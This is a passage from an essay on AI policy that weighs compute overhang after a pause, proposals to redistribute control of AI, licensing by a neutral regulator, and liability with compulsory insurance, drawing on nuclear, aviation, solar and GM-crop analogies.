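Another objection is that computing power would build up unused during a pause. When the pause ended, developers could immediately train much larger models, and AI might improve faster than people could adapt. Researchers call this an overhang. In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, published by AI Impacts, Jeffrey Heninger looked through several hundred graphs of technical progress for a similar jump after a pause. The closest example was the land speed record. It hardly rose between 1939 and 1963, partly because of the Second World War, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Drivers then put jet engines in cars and raised the record very quickly for two years.

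Heninger suggests that good examples are so rare because governments seldom lift a restriction completely, investors and skilled people leave a restricted industry, and suppliers that lose a major customer improve their products more slowly. These reasons apply well to a long ban on AI, since AI companies buy so many of the most advanced chips, but less well to a short pause with a fixed end, during which people would not change careers and chip makers would keep working. Anthropic's six-week delay is a small-scale example. An overhang is therefore a stronger objection to brief pauses than to long ones.

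### Directing it

Schneier and Sanders argued in August 2026 that people should try to change who controls AI and who benefits from it, rather than its pace. In their example, an AI assistant could give each doctor more time with patients, or managers could use it to give one doctor five times as many patients and dismiss the other four. The technology is the same either way, and the market determines which happens. They want companies to pay the energy and environmental costs of AI. They also want governments to raise taxes on profits and redistribute the revenue, tighten competition law, and legally require companies to consider more people than their main shareholders. In their view, pauses and bans on data centres do nothing about these problems, and no company's promise to hold back will work because China's models are freely available.

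The cases partly support them. German solar power shows that a government can change what companies build by changing what is profitable, and many opponents of data centres care more about electricity bills than about AI itself. But public ownership does not make a dangerous model safe. Stricter competition law could even make some dangers worse, because it is harder for a larger number of rivals to agree to hold back. Carlsmith worries, conversely, that strict international control of AI could concentrate power in one project or country. People who want to slow AI down and people who want to spread control of it may therefore support policies that work against each other.

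Schneier and Sanders' programme may also be harder to achieve than a pause on data centres. It would need major national laws on taxes and company ownership, which wealthy people and businesses have strong reasons to oppose, while local voters can refuse a building without such laws.

### Governing it

The public has most often succeeded in getting conditions placed on developers. These conditions leave developers with most of their profit, so developers have less reason to fight them. Some companies come to prefer settled rules, as Biogen did in Cambridge. But lawmakers may require only what companies already do, as California's SB 53 largely did.

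Carlsmith wants much stricter conditions for advanced AI. Before taking a risky step, a company would have to give a neutral body detailed evidence that the step was safe, and the body could refuse permission. Aviation regulators already work roughly this way, and they don't build aircraft, so the power to stop a project stays separate from the power to carry it out. Such a system would be hard to set up between countries, because the United States would not want to show an international body the secrets of its best models if Chinese officials might see them.

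Licensing would create the chokepoint that AI lacks, but regulators might find it harder to use than the one for reactors. As AI Impacts points out, anyone can recognise a nuclear power station under construction, while a data centre training a powerful model may look the same as one updating a search engine. Mistakes may also be more serious with AI, because a single system might endanger everyone. Two reactors are roughly twice as dangerous as one, so a regulator that prevents most reactor accidents has done most of its job.

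Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, which gives it a reason to be careful even where no specific rule applies. Suppose a precaution costs $15 million and lowers the chance of a $1 billion accident from 3% to 1%. It prevents $20 million of expected damage, so a company that must pay for accidents will take the precaution. But if the company has only $500 million to lose, the precaution saves it only $10 million, and it is better off taking the risk. Compulsory insurance can reduce this problem. American nuclear operators must carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund, although the law also caps their combined payments at about $16 billion.

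The effect of liability also depends on how profitable the technology is. Bayer gave up its GM maize in Britain when it faced conditions that included compensating other farmers. AI companies expect to earn far more, so they would probably accept such a duty and carry on, perhaps more carefully. The vetoed SB 1047 included liability for catastrophes, which SB 53 left out. Even a strong liability law would do little about the worst outcomes, because no one would survive to claim damages.
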